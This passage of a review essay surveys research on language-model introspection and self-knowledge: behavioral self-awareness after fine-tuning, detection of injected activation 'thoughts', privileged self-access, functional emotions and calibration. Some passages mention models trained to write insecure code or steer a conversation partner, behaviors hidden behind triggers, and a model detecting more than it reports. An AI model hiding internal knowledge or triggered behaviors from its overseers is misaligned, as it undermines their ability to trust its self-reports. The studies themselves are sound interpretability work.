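In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models could describe habits they had learned from examples alone. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open models, training one to prefer risky lotteries, another to write insecure code, and a third to get a conversation partner to say a particular word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers showed awareness of the habit 100 per cent of the time for risk, 85 per cent for code, and 66 or 56 per cent for the word game, depending on the word.

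These answers describe what the model tends to do, so they concern its future choices. But Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead the model to choose risky lotteries and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, even if the answer doesn't depend on the choices. This explanation is not in the paper, but it fits two other findings. The vectors for risk and for code had almost nothing in common, and swapping them produced self-aware answers only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the effect also weakens when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, whereas a good self-model would include the trigger.

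In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested directly whether a report and a choice have the same cause. They trained Qwen3 models to choose between products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character gave random weights to five features, such as a washing machine's price and noise, and the models saw only which product was the right choice. The researchers then calculated the weights implied by a model's choices, and separately asked the model to state them. The calculation uses only choices, so it recovers an implicit model much as the procedure of Richens and colleagues does.

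| Training steps, largest model | Correlation between its choices and the correct weights | Correlation between its stated weights and its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model chose well but could hardly describe how it was choosing. Its reports later became accurate, although nobody had trained it to give them. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports stayed poor, and models of two sizes ended up giving reports that were opposite to their choices.

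To find out why, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choices and to reports. They did this for 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same training data, but only one reported accurately. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, so accurate reports seem to draw on some of the same stored preferences as choices do. In a 40-layer model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate, perhaps because the preferences were then stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use them.

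This is good evidence that competence and accurate self-report do not always occur together. It is weaker evidence about self-models, because the questions were about what a character such as Gregor Samsa would prefer. A model could answer them correctly without representing the preferences as its own.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test of future choices, in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the first model could be simulating its own response to the hypothetical question. If so, it resembles the robot that predicts its next action by running its own program on an imaginary battery reading, without storing any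 description of itself.

### Detecting a change inside the network

Other studies concern internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told nine of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To inject the thought "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations that the word produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered.

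Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never falsely claimed to detect one. An answer counted as a success only if it reported the injection before naming the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own repeated mentions of the concept. Injections also did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey still describes the ability as highly unreliable.

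In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into the activations before that word, the model answered that the word was intentional. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own.

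Singh and colleagues doubt that a model needs information specifically about its activations to detect an injection. In Lindsey's main experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model that merely noticed something odd would give the same answers. They therefore added trials with no injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the prompts from injections. A signal that responds equally to odd prompts and altered activations is not specifically about the model. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, and they don't conclude that models are incapable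 of introspection.

The signal also seems to contain little about what the researcher injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, 4 to 54 per cent of Qwen3 235B's coherent answers reported detecting something, but no more than 14 per cent named the right concept at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". A mechanism that could read the injected concept should produce wrong guesses related to that concept.

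The controls also show that such a test can easily mislead. At many layers, the model was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, at the highest injection strength, it answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It still detected its own injections more often than that, so some of the effect remains.

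### How the detector works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected disturbance. By default, a set of late "gate" features pushes the model to answer "no". An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to different disturbances, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers set the most important gates back to their normal level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model's answer therefore depends causally on the disturbance, through a more complicated route than a general bias towards "yes".

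The ability to detect injections appeared at a specific stage of training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, training the model to imitate good answers did not produce the ability. The model began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one only after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Preference data from any one subject area produced some of the effect.

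Nayebi reads this result as support for the view that competence at distant goals produces self-knowledge. But nothing in the training that Macar and colleagues describe rewarded a model for detecting injections. The theorems concern information that helps an agent earn reward on its tasks, and the ability to detect injections looks more like a by-product.

Macar and colleagues also found that a model can detect more than it reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its rate of false claims from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

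A probe can find information that training did not put there. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one. They compared its answers with those of a linear probe reading the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, the rate expected from chance. By the end of the base model's training, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

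The same probe scored 37.2 per cent on the network before training, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. In separate random networks, a probe still located a strong disturbance with 21.5 per cent accuracy after 256 further words or word fragments. The network's design is enough to carry a trace of the disturbance forward. Competence cannot explain the trace, because an untrained network isn't competent at anything.

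The size of the injected vector also matters. Rubin and colleagues used one four times as long as a typical activation. When they moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh, the trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent, and neither figure measures a general capacity for introspection.

### Does the model know more than an observer?

Some studies test whether models have privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider could not match. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model can use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical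 model.

Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity explained. The most similar models included copies of one model that differed only in their random starting weights, which makes this a demanding control. All 21 models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that appear to require a model to access its own activations. In one test, experimenters label sentences according to the activations they produce in a model, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Llama 3.1 8B does this better than chance, but a simple classifier given only the words, before any processing by the network, did as well or better. When the labels were based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the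 sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

The sampling-temperature experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) supports the same conclusion, because an outside model judged a model's temperature as accurately as the model itself did.

This doesn't rule out a self-model built from public evidence. But it means a correct self-report is poor evidence that a model has inspected its own activations, unless the experimenters changed those activations or compared the report with what an observer could infer.

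### Functional emotions

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains representations of emotion concepts. According to a summary of their findings in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering the model with these representations changes its preferences and how often it misbehaves, so the model uses the information they contain.

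It is less clear whether the information is about the model. The directions for the present speaker overlap with directions the researchers extracted from stories about other people, so the model may use the same mechanisms for its own side of a conversation as for a character in a novel. "Present speaker" could work like the letter painted on the robot's chassis, linking general knowledge about emotions to whoever is about to speak.

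If a pattern resembling fear makes a model cautious, the model has a state that works somewhat like fear, but it needs a separate representation to encode the fact that it is in that state. The summary of the Anthropic study does not report such a representation.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) questions even the comparison with emotions. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's representations change its output without these wider effects.

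### Knowing what it doesn't know

The evidence about how well models judge their own abilities is closer to what the theorems cover. According to Macar and colleagues, a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers. But the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident.

One could also count how often a model guesses, instead of declining, on questions that it cannot answer correctly. A high rate looks like missing self-knowledge. But a model may know that it is probably wrong and guess anyway, because it learned to answer when a guess costs nothing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right should answer whenever

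p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

Suppose a hypothetical model is given 300 questions and estimates its chance of answering each one correctly with perfect accuracy. That chance is 90 per cent for 100 of the questions, 60 per cent for another 100, and 20 per cent for the rest.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answers when its chance is above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
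|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 170 | 130 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The model's self-knowledge is perfect in every row, yet the rate ranges from 5 to 100 per cent. A model with no self-knowledge could also get a rate of 0 by declining every question. The rate helps people decide whether to trust an answer, but it depends on both what a model knows about itself and how willing it is to be wrong. Separating the two requires varying the penalty, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they told models to answer only above a stated level of confidence.

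### A network's own actions

Engineers have built robots that model their own bodies for years. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists several systems trained to predict their own structure or movement. These systems show that a machine can model its own body, but not that competence produces such a model, because their designers trained them to have one.

*From Prediction to Self* starts with a small network of 192 units that has no self-model. The network predicts a four-channel signal, and its actions alter one of the channels. After the experimenter disconnected the action, the network recovered 74.8 per cent of its original accuracy, compared with 57.2 per cent for a control with statistically similar but unrelated actions. The paper takes this as evidence that the network had implicitly separated its own effects from everything else.

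The next experiment tested whether the network kept a readable record of having acted. During the 50 steps after a burst of action ended, a probe identified only 12.3 per cent of moments as "recently acted", even though the network had been trained in part to encode this. Adding a fading trace of recent actions as an input raised the figure to 56.5 per cent. The paper calls the difference between using one's actions and representing them an "encoding gap".

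Three details of the design make the gap less surprising. The action altered the signal immediately, so remembering a burst after it ended did not improve prediction. The training method also did not pass errors back through earlier time steps, which is the usual way to train such a network to remember. And a random generator chose the actions, so the network had no internal information about them, and the extra input supplied almost exactly what the probe was meant to detect. These objections are not in the paper, and its figures for the gap come from a single run.

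### Did the models need to know?

A selection theorem about self-knowledge requires tasks in which the best action depends on a fact about the agent, and a measure of how well the agent does on them. None of the language-model studies described here includes both for the self-knowledge it tests.

The injection experiments are the furthest from what the theorems cover. Claude Opus 4.1 missed most injections, but nobody injects concepts into it in ordinary use, so missing them doesn't hurt its performance there. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect either success or failure on this test.

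Atkinson and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing products according to the weights, but not for stating the weights. Ignoring them would have led the model to choose the wrong products, and the weights could be recovered from its choices. If the model instead had to describe the weights to a second model that made the choices, accuracy would matter, and one could measure how much an inaccurate description worsened those choices.

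Of the language model studies, the one by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest, because its thresholds change when a model should answer. But the models had already read the question, so they could respond to its apparent difficulty without any standing information about their own error rates.

*From Prediction to Self* includes the only direct comparison between networks that need information about their actions and networks that don't. Networks in both groups were trained to encode whether they were currently acting. In one group, the action affected the signal two steps later, while in the other it had no causal link to the network's state. After that training stopped, the encoding remained 94.9 per cent accurate in the first group but fell to 53.9 per cent in the second.

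The paper concludes that networks maintain a self-representation only when it is useful for prediction. But the experimenter froze all the weights before the final test, so neither network could have discarded a useless encoding during the test. Whatever made the second network fail was already present when training ended. A clearer test would let both groups of networks keep learning their ordinary task after the extra training stopped, then check which still encoded the fact.
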